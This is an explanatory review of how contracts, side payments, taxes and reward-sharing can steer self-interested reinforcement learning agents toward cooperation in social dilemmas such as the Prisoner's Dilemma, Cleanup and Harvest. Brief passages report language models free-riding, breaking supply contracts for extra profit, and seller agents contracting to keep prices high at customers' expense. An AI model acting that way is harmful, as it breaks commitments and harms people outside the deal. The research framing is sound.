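# Reshaping the incentives of self-interested agents through contracts, side payments and learned planners

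## Social dilemmas and two ways to treat them

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose when everyone does. Examples include fishing fleets that empty a common fishery and farmers who each wait for someone else to repair a shared irrigation channel. Economists have studied such situations for about a century, and computer scientists now study them in simulations. They put several learning programs in a simulated world, let each pursue its own reward, and measure how much the group earns, which is often much less than it could have earned. One family of remedies leaves the programs selfish but changes what their actions earn them, through contracts, shared rewards, gifts, fines or taxes.

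### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the best-known social dilemma, two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Get It in Writing* (2023), a paper by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell on contracts between learning programs. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
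| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by one unit whatever the other does, from −1 to 0 against a cooperator and from −3 to −2 against a defector. This makes defection a dominant action, which a selfish player can choose without predicting what the other will do. Defecting also lowers the other player's payoff by two units in either case.

Welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs, is therefore −2 if both cooperate, −3 if one does and −4 if neither does. Yet mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A player who switches alone from defecting to cooperating falls from −2 to −3. Both players would prefer the −1 they each get from mutual cooperation, but neither can reach that outcome alone.

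Players have two reasons to defect here, which *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) calls greed and fear. Greed is the wish to exploit a cooperator (getting 0 rather than −1), and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited (getting −2 rather than −3). Some dilemmas involve only one of these, but the Prisoner's Dilemma involves both, so removing only greed still leaves players a reason to defect.

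### Learning agents and Markov games

The players in most of the experiments are reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Each agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The usual model of a world with several agents is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as having a set of states, which describe such things as where everyone stands and how dirty the river is, and a set of actions for each agent. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and every agent's action, and a reward function for each agent gives what that agent earns. Each agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The Prisoner's Dilemma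 is a very small Markov game, with one state in which each player moves once.

Learning alongside other agents is harder than learning alone because the others are part of each agent's environment, which changes as they learn. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the theory of single-agent learning carries over exactly when the other agents keep their policies fixed, so it fails when they are learning too. A group of selfish learners can therefore do badly either because their interests conflict or because they have failed to find what would serve them.

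### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues built the two simulated worlds that most later work uses as test dilemmas. In Cleanup, five agents move about a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a river some distance away, and once it covers 40 per cent of the water, no apples grow at all. Each episode starts with the river past that point, so no agent can eat until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and any agent can eat the apples that result, so a selfish agent does best by staying in the field while others clean the river.

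In Harvest, each apple again gives a reward of 1, and apples grow back faster near other apples. At each step, an empty spot regrows with probability 5 per cent if three or more apples remain within two cells, 2 per cent if two remain, 0.5 per cent if one remains, and never if none do. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains 1 but leaves the patch empty for everyone for the rest of the episode. Harvest has no river, so agents don't need to do unrewarded work as they do in Cleanup, but they must hold back. In the original versions of both games, an agent can also give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

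Selfish learners do not always fail in these worlds. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained selfish agents in Harvest, adding players one at a time. With two to four players, the agents kept the orchard productive in all five training runs. With five to seven, they stripped it early in the episode and then had nothing. The picker keeps the whole apple, while the cost of slower regrowth is spread over the group, so the picker's share of that cost shrinks as the group grows. Christoffersen and colleagues also found that with only two agents in Harvest, plain selfish training gave higher welfare than any other method they tried, because the map was wide enough for the two to stay out of each other's way.

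Failure in Cleanup is more a matter of degree. Willis and colleagues started their agents with the skill of cleaning already learned. In one recorded run three of seven agents cleaned at the start, left for the field as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped. That is enough to keep everyone fed and well short of what the river could support. Agents that must discover cleaning for themselves do worse. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, report that selfish agents in a five-player Cleanup rarely clean at all. Nor is the problem peculiar to small networks trained from nothing, since Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, found that teams of current language models mostly drift towards free-riding in a variant of Cleanup and exhaust the orchard in a variant of Harvest. (Maps, group sizes and episode lengths vary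 between these papers, so their apple counts do not compare.)

A poor result by selfish learners does not by itself prove that a game is a dilemma. Willis and colleagues also tested a world of coloured mushrooms, in which red ones give a reward of 1 to the eater and green ones give 2, split among everybody. Although the immediate rewards set private interest against common interest, eating a mushroom makes more of its colour grow, so over a whole episode the green ones were the better choice even for a purely selfish agent. Selfish agents that learned the game directly still ate almost nothing but red. Agents learned that green was better when the researchers introduced the other players gradually, whereas performance fell slightly as agents shared more of their rewards. Changing the rewards can resolve a conflict of interest, but it does not help when the agents' interests already agree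 and the agents have not learned this.

### Giving agents concern for others

One way to treat a real dilemma is to change what the agents want. Hughes and colleagues took a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α · (average of max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0)) − β · (average of max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0))

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, the averages run over the other agents j, α measures dislike of being behind, and β measures dislike of being ahead. In worlds that unfold over time, each reward is replaced with a running total in which older rewards count for less. In Cleanup, when five agents disliked being ahead, two of them ended up cleaning consistently. In Harvest, one agent that disliked being behind was enough to save the orchard because it fined the others for overpicking, but the fines destroyed much of what the group had gained.

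The formula does not rule out mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who defects against a cooperator ends three units ahead, so its utility is −3β, against −1 from cooperating. With β above one third, it prefers to cooperate. Against a defector, however, cooperating still means −3 instead of −2, plus a penalty for being behind. The formula thus removes greed as a reason to defect but leaves fear, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Benevolence does better in this game, because a player that adds the other's reward to its own with a weight above one half will cooperate whatever the other does. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines benevolence with fairness. In two-player Cleanup, its agents collected significantly more than inequity-averse ones, and selfish agents collected the least.

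Concern for others works well when one designer can install it in every agent, but a benevolent player can do badly in a mixed group. When it cooperates against a selfish opponent, it gets −3. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their agents, which dislike being ahead, are easy to exploit and need a population largely like themselves. Something similar happened when Guo and colleagues put five different language models in one Cleanup team. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies.

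### Leaving agents selfish and changing the payoffs

The other treatment changes the agents' incentives without changing their goals. Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate it with a contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma under which any player who defects owes the other 1.5. This payment is a transfer, meaning it moves reward from one player to another. A lone defector now gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, and the cooperator gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. If both defect, the two payments cancel.

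| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now dominant, because it gives −1 instead of −1.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 instead of −2 against a defector. The contract therefore removes both greed and fear, and mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. Without the contract, defecting gains one unit, so any fine above 1 has the same effect. Welfare in each cell is unchanged because the transfers sum to zero (budget balance). When both players cooperate, neither pays a fine.

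Whether a selfish player signs depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if it refuses the deal. Here, a refusal returns both players to the original table, where they get −2 each. Signing gets them −1 each, so both sign.

Once there is a contract to sign, though, players can also make threats about it, and Nash equilibrium does not rule out empty threats. Suppose A drafts the contract and may offer B something extra for signing, and B threatens to refuse anything below 0.9. If A believes this and pays 0.9, A ends at −1.9 and B at −0.1. Neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But B's threat is empty, because if A offered only 0.1, B would get −0.9 by signing and −2 by refusing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to be an equilibrium from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.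 In a Markov game, that means every state. Garrido-Merchán identifies this requirement with the reinforcement learning principle that an optimal plan must remain optimal from any state the agent may be in.

The example assumes that something can observe who defected and collect the 1.5. In the model of Christoffersen and colleagues, an accepted contract changes the agents' rewards directly, so no agent can break it, but between real parties someone has to enforce the contract.

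The main reason to accept that burden is that agents have different owners. In Mohamed and colleagues' example, autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Most ways of building in concern for others require an agent to read the others' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues instead had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees the others do. In Cleanup, these agents produced about as much as agents that could read the others' actual rewards. But each manufacturer would still have to build in concern for its competitors' customers and trust the competitors to do the same, at the risk of receiving −3 if they don't. A contract doesn't require trust in the other side's goals, but both sides must value whatever is transferred.

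### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

Economists developed two rival ways of correcting payoffs long before anyone applied the idea to software. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou observed that industrialists attend to the private product of their operations, not the social product, so self-interest puts resources to their best use only where the two coincide. The Pigouvian remedy is a tax, set by an authority, equal to the harm that an action does to others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting harms the other player by 2 units, so the authority charges 2 for each defection. Defecting against a cooperator then yields −2 instead of the −1 from cooperating, and selfish players cooperate. The tax applies whether or not the players agree to it. The money also leaves the game, so two players who defected anyway would end at −4 each, compared with −2 under the contract.

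Before 1960, economists of almost every political persuasion accepted this approach, according to Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase*. If a rancher's cattle trampled a neighbour's crops, they thought the government should stop the rancher or at least tax the damage. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that the two neighbours could settle the matter themselves. According to FindLaw's account of the argument, the law must make clear whether the rancher is liable, and bargaining must cost nothing. Under these conditions, the neighbours reach the same outcome whichever of them the law favours, and that outcome maximises the value of production. *The Problem of Social Cost* itself requires the pricing system to operate "without cost".

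In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who can bargain will cooperate whatever the law says about defecting, and the law decides only who would have to pay whom. Suppose each player has the right to defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so any price between 1 and 2 for cooperation suits both. Now suppose each needs the other's permission to defect. Defecting would gain a player 1 and lose the other 2, so no price for permission suits both, and they cooperate. The 1.5 fine is midway between 1 and 2, the range over which they could bargain.

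Researchers have since given learning agents many versions of both ideas, which differ in who sets the transfers, when the transfers become binding, and who pays them. The transfers may be set by one of the players, by all of them in agreement, or by a planner outside the game. The 1.5 fine binds once both players sign, before either has moved, and Pigou's tax binds without a signature, but an agent that simply hands reward to another during play makes no commitment about the next step. A defector compensates the other player under the contract and pays the authority under the tax, while a planner that rewards good conduct instead of taxing defection needs a source for the reward.

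## Binding contracts that agents propose and accept

The 1.5-unit fine solves the Prisoner's Dilemma once someone has drafted it and both players have signed. But a selfish player may draft a contract that suits only itself, or refuse a good one in the hope of better terms. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore made drafting and signing part of the game, so that agents choose contracts as selfishly as they choose actions. They proved that, under some demanding conditions, the group still reaches the highest welfare the game allows. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), extended the theory to games in which agents see only part of what is going on.

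### The contracting game

A contract in this model has two parts. One is a rule for transfers during play. For every state s and every combination of actions a, it gives agent i a transfer θᵢ(s, a), which is positive if the agent receives reward and negative if it pays. The transfers always sum to zero:

θ₁(s, a) + θ₂(s, a) + … + θₙ(s, a) = 0

The other part is a payment on signing, which also sums to zero but doesn't depend on what the agents do afterwards. The transfer rule changes which actions are worth taking, while the signing payment only divides the proceeds among the agents.

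Before play starts, one agent (the proposer) picks a contract from a permitted set, and each of the other agents accepts or refuses it. If all accept, the agents make the signing payments and play the original game, but with agent i's reward at each step changed from rᵢ to rᵢ + θᵢ. If any agent refuses, the contract is void and everyone plays the original game with its original rewards. An agent that can predict how the others will play therefore never has to accept a contract that leaves it worse off than playing without one.

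As with the 1.5 fine, a contract raises welfare only if it leads the agents to play differently.

### Why every equilibrium maximises welfare

The theorem covers Markov games in which every agent observes the full state. With one proposer and a rich enough set of permitted contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game maximises welfare. Proving only that some equilibrium is good is usually much easier, but the players could still settle on a bad one.

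The argument works backwards, from play under a contract to the decision to sign and then to the choice of what to propose.

A contract can get self-interested agents to follow the joint plan that maximises welfare, which is the plan a single controller of all the agents would follow. The contract fines any agent that departs from the plan and shares the fine among the others. The fine is larger than anything an agent could gain by departing, over the whole game. At the last step, nobody departs, because the fine would exceed the gain. Knowing this, nobody departs at the step before, and so on back to the start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan is mutual cooperation and any fine above 1 is high enough.

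An agent accepts a contract if it would get more under it than in the original game. Subgame perfection rules out empty threats to hold out for more. With three or more agents, two of them may refuse a contract that would benefit both, because each expects the other to refuse and cannot save the deal by accepting alone. This problem disappears if agents answer one after another, because the last to answer then knows that its own answer decides the outcome.

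The proposer can foresee all this. Its own payoff equals total welfare minus whatever the others receive, and it needs to leave them only their outside options. Those don't depend on what it proposes, since a refusal always leads back to the original game. The proposer therefore keeps every extra unit of welfare and has a selfish reason to maximize the total. If an equilibrium fell short of the maximum, the proposer could switch to the contract with the high fines, leave each of the others slightly above its outside option, and keep nearly all of the added welfare. But in equilibrium the proposer cannot gain by switching contracts, so every equilibrium must maximize total welfare.

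All the agents in this argument are self-interested. The proposer behaves like an investor who has bought out every other shareholder at a fixed price, and so bears the full loss if the firm's value falls.

### Who keeps the gain

The same reasoning determines how the players split the gain, and the split is as lopsided as possible. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A proposes the contract with the 1.5 fine and adds a clause under which B pays A on signing.

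| | A gets | B gets | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Fine of 1.5, no payment on signing | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Fine of 1.5, B pays 0.9 on signing | −0.1 | −1.9 | −2 |
| Fine of 1.5, B pays 1 on signing | 0 | −2 | −2 |

If A demands 0.9, B signs, because −1.9 is better than −2. The same is true of any demand below 1. At 1, B is indifferent, but in equilibrium it signs. If it refused, A would have no best demand, since it could always ask for slightly more and still get a signature. A ends with 0, the same payoff it would have got by defecting against a cooperator in the original game. B ends where it would have been without a contract, so the whole gain of 2 units goes to A.

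Choosing the proposer at random would give each player −1 on average, though one of them would still get −2 each time. The theorem depends on the proposer being able to make a final offer, so it is not easy to make the split more even by letting B propose contracts too. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) notes, citing the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, that such contracts are not necessarily best responses when every player can write them.

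Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, found that learning programs discover the proposer's advantage on their own. Their world has one adviser and one worker. The adviser sees the whole 10-by-10 grid but cannot move, while the worker moves around collecting apples but sees only nearby cells. In one version, the adviser gives its advice for free. In another, it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that states how often its advice will serve the worker's interests and what share of the worker's reward it would take in return. If the worker refuses, it gets no advice. The table shows average rewards per episode when the two have identical goals.

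| Worker's field of view | Worker without advice | Free advice: worker, adviser | Contract: worker, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell each way | −20.81 | 53.72, 53.72 | 6.31, 78.49 |
| Five cells each way | 11.69 | 53.67, 53.67 | 20.13, 80.95 |

The adviser took about 79 per cent of the joint gain over the worker acting alone when the worker saw little, and 89 per cent when it saw more. In theory it could have taken everything. But the worker did far better with free advice than with a contract. The pair's combined reward was also lower under contracts than under free advice in all twelve combinations of shared or conflicting interests and narrow or wide view, although some of the differences are small. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares accepting a contract with refusing it, and here refusing meant getting no advice. These contracts also had no separate payment on signing,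 so a single number had to set both the incentives and the price. Still, when one party can withhold something it might otherwise have given away, introducing "mutually beneficial" contracts can leave the other worse off even though it signs willingly.

### What the enforcer must be able to observe

A contract that fines departures from a plan works only if someone can detect a departure and identify who was responsible. This requirement, called detectable deviations, is weaker than observing everything. In Cleanup, for example, it would be enough to know which agents were due to clean at each step and which of them did, without knowing why an agent stayed in the field.

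The enforcer must know who defected because the transfers must sum to zero. Suppose the enforcer in a Prisoner's Dilemma learns only how many players defected. Let A receive x if nobody defects and y if one player does, so that B receives −x and −y. A prefers cooperating with a cooperator only if −1 + x ≥ 0 + y, which puts y at least one unit below x. B prefers it only if −1 − x ≥ 0 − y, which puts y at least one unit above x. No x and y satisfy both conditions. Whatever the contract takes from one player after an anonymous defection goes to the other, who then has a reason to defect.

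An authority that could destroy reward would not have this difficulty. It could take 1.5 from each player whenever either defected, so a lone defector would get −1.5 instead of −1. But neither player would receive the reward it took, so welfare would fall each time the authority imposed the penalty.

In the journal version, Haupt and colleagues drop the assumption of full observation and prove a more modest result, that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state. The reasoning is close to that behind the original theorem. Adding a contract to the permitted set doesn't change the agents' outside options, because refusal still leads to the original game. The proposer keeps the extra welfare, so it has reason to use the new contract only if welfare rises, and it can ignore the contract otherwise. How close the group gets to maximum welfare then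 depends on which contracts the designer has permitted.

Agents have to learn how to use the contracts a designer permits, and a set that contains the ideal contract is of little help if they never find it. This is a reason not to permit every conceivable contract, even if a richer set is always better in principle.

### Training agents to use contracts

The theorem assumes that players already know what each contract would bring them, but reinforcement learning agents start without this knowledge. If they learn to propose, sign and play all at once, an agent's first experience of a contract is likely to be poor, because it does not yet know how to avoid the fines and the other agents haven't yet learned to respond to the new incentives. The agent therefore learns to refuse contracts. It then gets no more practice under them and cannot discover that they would have benefited it later.

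In a game with one move, agents can overcome this problem because the consequences of a contract show up at once. Ordinary training fails in a world such as Cleanup, where the benefit of paying somebody to clean appears many steps later, and only if the cleaner has learned to clean.

Christoffersen and colleagues dealt with the problem by splitting training into two phases, a method they called MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning). In the first phase, the training program draws contracts from the permitted set and imposes them on the agents, which learn to play under whichever one is in force. Each agent observes the contract along with the state, so a single policy covers the whole set. The name comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one learner prepares for many possible reward functions. Here, each contract amounts to a different reward function. In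 the second phase, the agents keep their learned policies and work out which contracts to propose and accept. By then, they can predict fairly well how everyone will behave under a given contract.

Contracts are imposed only during training, and agents in the finished system are free to refuse them. But someone has to run that first phase for all the agents together, which is simple in a laboratory but harder when the agents have different owners. Those owners would have to let their programs practise under contracts they had not agreed to.

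The experiments also simplify the contracts themselves. The researchers wrote each game's contract terms in advance and left the agents only one number to settle. In Cleanup, for example, a contract can promise an agent a payment from the others for each piece of waste it clears, leaving only the price to be agreed. Whoever writes such a contract must already know that the group does too little cleaning. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) starts from this limitation and has language models negotiate the terms themselves.

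### Results in five games

Christoffersen and colleagues tested MOCA in five games, ranging from single-move ones such as the Prisoner's Dilemma to simulated worlds of traffic, pollution and a shared resource, with groups of two, four and eight agents. They ran each experiment five times and compared contracting with three alternatives:

- separate training, in which each agent learns selfishly from its own reward;
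- joint training, in which a single learner controls all the agents and tries to maximise their total reward;
- gifting, in which agents can hand reward to one another during play without a prior agreement.

Contracting generally gave the highest welfare. The comparison with separate training is the most relevant to the theory, since both sets of agents are selfish and differ only in whether they can sign contracts. The comparison with gifting suggests that prior commitment matters, not just the ability to transfer reward.

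A jointly trained controller that chooses every agent's actions would do at least as well as contracting agents if it learned perfectly, because it aims at welfare directly and has no incentive problem to solve. When it does worse, the cause must be imperfect learning. The controller has to search over combinations of actions, and eight agents with eight actions each have almost 17 million combinations at every step. Agents that sign a contract and then each maximize their own payoff have a much smaller problem to solve. Contracts may therefore be useful even to a designer who owns all the agents and could order them to cooperate.

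The two exceptions were two-agent Harvest, where there was little conflict for a contract to resolve, and the public goods game. In such a game, each player decides how much to put into a common pool, the pool grows and everyone shares it equally, so a selfish player leaves the contributing to others. Five runs per setting are also few, given how much results can vary between training runs.

MOCA failed on the Prisoner's Dilemma in a later test. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran the released code with the same payoffs and averaged the results over ten runs. The agents settled on mutual defection after only a few rounds of training, just as agents without contracts did. Zhu and colleagues explain that MOCA could not find a contract acceptable to everyone without a specially chosen set of contracts and hand-written rules. They were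 testing a competitor to their own method and may have tuned it less carefully, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is about the easiest dilemma there is. The failure fits Haupt and colleagues' description of contract-set design as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A larger set contains better contracts but makes them harder for the agents to find. In the successful experiments, the hand-built contract already supplied a good part of the solution.

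### Contracts that bind actions

Some earlier contracts worked without payments. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) let agents promise actions. Their main test was a three-player game called Gifting, in which players give each other chips rather than reward. Each player starts with five chips of its own colour and on each turn must either give one to another player or discard one. When these starting chips run out, the player holding the most chips of any colour wins a prize of 1, which is shared if players tie.

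Giving away a chip only helps a rival, so selfish learners soon discard all their chips and end in a three-way draw worth one third each. Two players who swapped chips would beat the third and get one half each, but each would do even better by receiving chips and giving none back. When a program that copied its partner's moves replaced one player, the partner did learn to give, but the learners could not become reliable partners themselves.

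Contracts let the agents rely on each other. At every step, each agent may name a partner, an action for the partner to take and an action it will take in return. If two agents propose the same contract, it becomes binding, and the game removes every other action from their choices. When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the two consistently shared the prize and the third got nothing. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the winning pair, and rewards fluctuated throughout training.

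The total prize is always 1, so these contracts added nothing to welfare and only shifted the prize from the outsider to the signatories. The model of Christoffersen and colleagues avoids this within the game by requiring every player to sign, but it does not protect people outside the game. Two sellers whose programs contract to keep prices high are also maximising the sum of the players' payoffs, because that sum leaves out their customers' losses.

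A clear advantage of contracts that bind actions is that nobody needs to own anything transferable. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of cooperation among language models, notes that players often cannot transfer utility, as when someone is emotionally attached to an item that would mean little to anyone else. Zhu and colleagues also object that altering agents' rewards may not be feasible. In their scheme, each agent announces what it plans to do, sees the others' plans, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they carry out the announced plans; otherwise, each acts freely. Their agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a public goods game with groups of up to ten, they agreed on a joint plan more than 99 per cent of the time.

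This scheme lacks the guarantee of the contracting theorem. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to announce defection gains nothing by announcing cooperation. To steer agents towards the better equilibrium, Zhu and colleagues added a training penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting alone. With a single proposer and payments, the mutual defection equilibrium doesn't arise, because the proposer would give up money by leaving things as they were.

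Payments can also settle in one round some conflicts that promises of action can settle only over several. Zhu and colleagues tested a game in which two players each choose to yield or push. If both choose the same action, each gets 0. If one yields and the other pushes, the one that yields gets −1 and the other gets 2. Pushing is dominant, so selfish players get nothing, although their total would be 1 if only one yielded. Promises about a single round cannot help, because the player that yields would lose by it. The agents needed commitments that spanned several rounds, and with these they learned to take turns, which earns each player an average of 0.5 per round. With payments, each could get 0.5 in a single round if the player that pushes paid 1.5 to the player that yields.

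Hughes and colleagues expected that agreeing on individual actions would be too fine-grained in larger worlds where agents move around. A contract that pays for clean water, by contrast, can let the cleaner choose its own route.

### Enforcement that cannot fail

Agents cannot break either kind of contract described so far. The theorem also allows fines of any size. In practice, an agent can only pay a fine out of what it owns, so a fine does little to deter an agent that could gain more than that by cheating.

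Hughes and colleagues tried a softer version in the Gifting game. An agent that signed a contract had six steps to keep its promise, or it lost 1 unit of reward, as much as the whole prize. Agents at first learned to avoid contracts, for much the same reason that ordinary training fails with payment contracts. While still acting at random, they were penalised for breaking most of the contracts they signed, so they stopped signing them before they were able to keep them. The researchers avoided this by making agents offer a randomly chosen contract with a probability of at least 50 per cent during training.

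After that, agents learned to sign contracts and mostly comply with them. They began with contracts in which both sides promised to discard, which are easy to keep but achieve nothing, and later learned to exchange chips. But they gave fewer chips than agents whose contracts were unbreakable, probably because partners did not always keep their promises and some of the original greed and fear remained. The penalty here was large and automatic, and the enforcer never made a mistake about who had broken a promise. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can be even less dependable. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) found that language models often broke supply contracts for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to meet.

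## Standing agreements to share reward

Someone writing a contract that fines defection or pays for cleaning has to work out which actions count in each game. Under a simpler agreement that doesn't specify actions, each agent commits before play starts to give the others a fixed share of its reward in return for a fixed share of theirs. An agent that harms the others then reduces its own income, whatever form the harm takes.

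In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player keeps a share s of its payoff and passes the remaining 1 − s to the other. The payoffs are zero or negative, so passing on a share means that the other player bears part of the loss. Against a cooperator, the two actions give:

- cooperate: s(−1) + (1 − s)(−1) = −1
- defect: s(0) + (1 − s)(−3) = 3s − 3

Cooperating is at least as good if −1 ≥ 3s − 3, which means s ≤ 2/3. Against a defector, they give:

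- cooperate: s(−3) + (1 − s)(0) = −3s
- defect: s(−2) + (1 − s)(−2) = −2

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if −3s ≥ −2, which again means s ≤ 2/3. The threshold is the same in both cases because defecting always raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. A player that keeps s of the gain and bears 1 − s of the harm therefore does equally well either way at s = 2/3, and cooperation is dominant when s is lower. At s = 1/2, the payoff table is the same as under the 1.5 fine, but nobody has to find out who defected.

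### How much self-interest a game tolerates

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses this threshold to measure how hard a dilemma is. A game's symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that all players can keep while cooperation is still dominant for each of them, though they may be indifferent at the threshold itself. A lower level means a harder dilemma. If each act of cooperation raises welfare, the level exists and is at least 1/n for n players. This is because when everyone keeps 1/n and divides the rest evenly among the others, each player receives the average payoff and so wants the total to be as high as possible.

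Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting lowers the other player's payoff by 3 instead of 2, has a level of 3/4. Two other standard games, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, have a level of 2/3. Players in Chicken defect out of greed, because defecting raises their own payoff only against a cooperator, while players in the Stag Hunt defect out of fear, because it does so only against a defector. Both games score as harder than the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it has both motives. The temptation to defect is worth 1 in all three games, but giving in to it in Chicken or the Stag Hunt lowers the other player's payoff by only 2, so a player that shares the harm has less to lose.

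Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups if each player's cooperation helps everyone a little. Suppose defecting in a group of n players still gains a player 1 and costs the others 2, spread evenly among them. Each of the others loses only 2/(n − 1) and passes only a small part of that loss back to the defector, so the share of reward that a player can keep and still have reason to cooperate falls to 2/(n + 1). That share doesn't fall if each player's cooperation helps just one neighbour and players direct their transfers to whoever helps them.

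| Players | Cooperation helps everyone equally | Cooperation helps one neighbour, who alone shares with the helper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 2/11 | 2/3 |

To find such arrangements, Willis and colleagues let each player give different shares to different players, and maximise the smallest share that any player keeps. They call that maximum the general self-interest level. They compute it with a linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. The constraints ensure that no player would gain by defecting in any case, and the number of cases doubles with each added player. A laptop took 0.02 seconds for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17.

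Inequality between players raises the question of how to divide the reward. In one example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, player A earns three times what B would earn in the same position, so mutual cooperation gives them 9 and 3. Cooperation becomes dominant for both if each keeps half of its own reward, B gives A the other half, and A gives B one eighteenth. This leaves 4 units of A's reward unassigned. A can't keep them, because a larger stake in its own reward would tempt it to defect. If they go to B, both players end with 6, and A may reasonably object. Willis and colleagues suggest giving the surplus to a third party, "the lawyer", who divides it among those who cooperated, for instance so that A ends with 8 and B with 4. But the lawyer would have to know who cooperated, which would make the agreement much less simple.

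Equal shares cannot assign roles either. In another of their games, welfare is highest when exactly two of three players cooperate. Equal sharing makes each of the three possible pairs an equilibrium but gives the players no way to choose among them. Unequal shares can determine in advance which two cooperate, but this lowers the general self-interest level to 3/11.

### Shares in Harvest and Cleanup

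Nobody can write out the full payoff table of a simulated world, so in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by training agents. They started with seven selfish agents and gradually lowered the share of its own reward that each kept, to find the largest share at which welfare was not statistically worse than the best they measured. That share was between 29 and 33 per cent in Harvest, and between 25 and 29 per cent in Cleanup. An equal split would have left each agent with 14 per cent. At 29 per cent, an agent's own apple is still worth two and a half times as much to it as an apple that another agent eats.

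In Harvest, the group's average total rose from 295 apples when agents kept a third of their own reward to 540 when they kept 29 per cent. In a recorded run of Cleanup, one agent became a full-time cleaner. It ate no apples itself, so its only reward was its share of the others'.

Even so, the best total for seven agents in Harvest was lower than a single agent had earned alone. Sharing everything equally had given the agents a common interest, but they still had not learned to keep out of each other's way. All seven would have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh picked.

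### Learning the shares: D3C

Willis and colleagues set the shares for the agents, whereas Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, had agents adjust the shares themselves while learning to play. The goal was to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. A value of 1 means that selfish play does no damage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' total loss is 4 in equilibrium and 2 at best, so the price of anarchy is 2.

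In their traffic example, four drivers each have a 65-minute commute. Then a shortcut opens that is faster for any one driver, whatever the others do. All four take it, and the congestion raises the commute to 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

Adding 10 to every loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers the ratio from 2 to 24/22, about 1.09, although no player has any new reason to act differently. The self-interest level stays at 2/3. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the ratio, and in their experiments the agents follow changes in losses, not ratios.

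Each D3C agent controls how its own loss is divided among the group. At the start it bears 99 per cent itself and the others bear the rest, so changing the division doesn't change the total. Calculating the price of anarchy exactly would require knowing both the worst equilibrium and the best outcome, so Gemp and colleagues derived an upper bound that applies to the small region the agents cross in one learning step. To reduce this bound, an agent keeps its current division while its loss is falling and changes it when its loss is rising. In the simulated worlds, an agent tries a slightly different division for a few rounds of training and moves away from it if results get worse.

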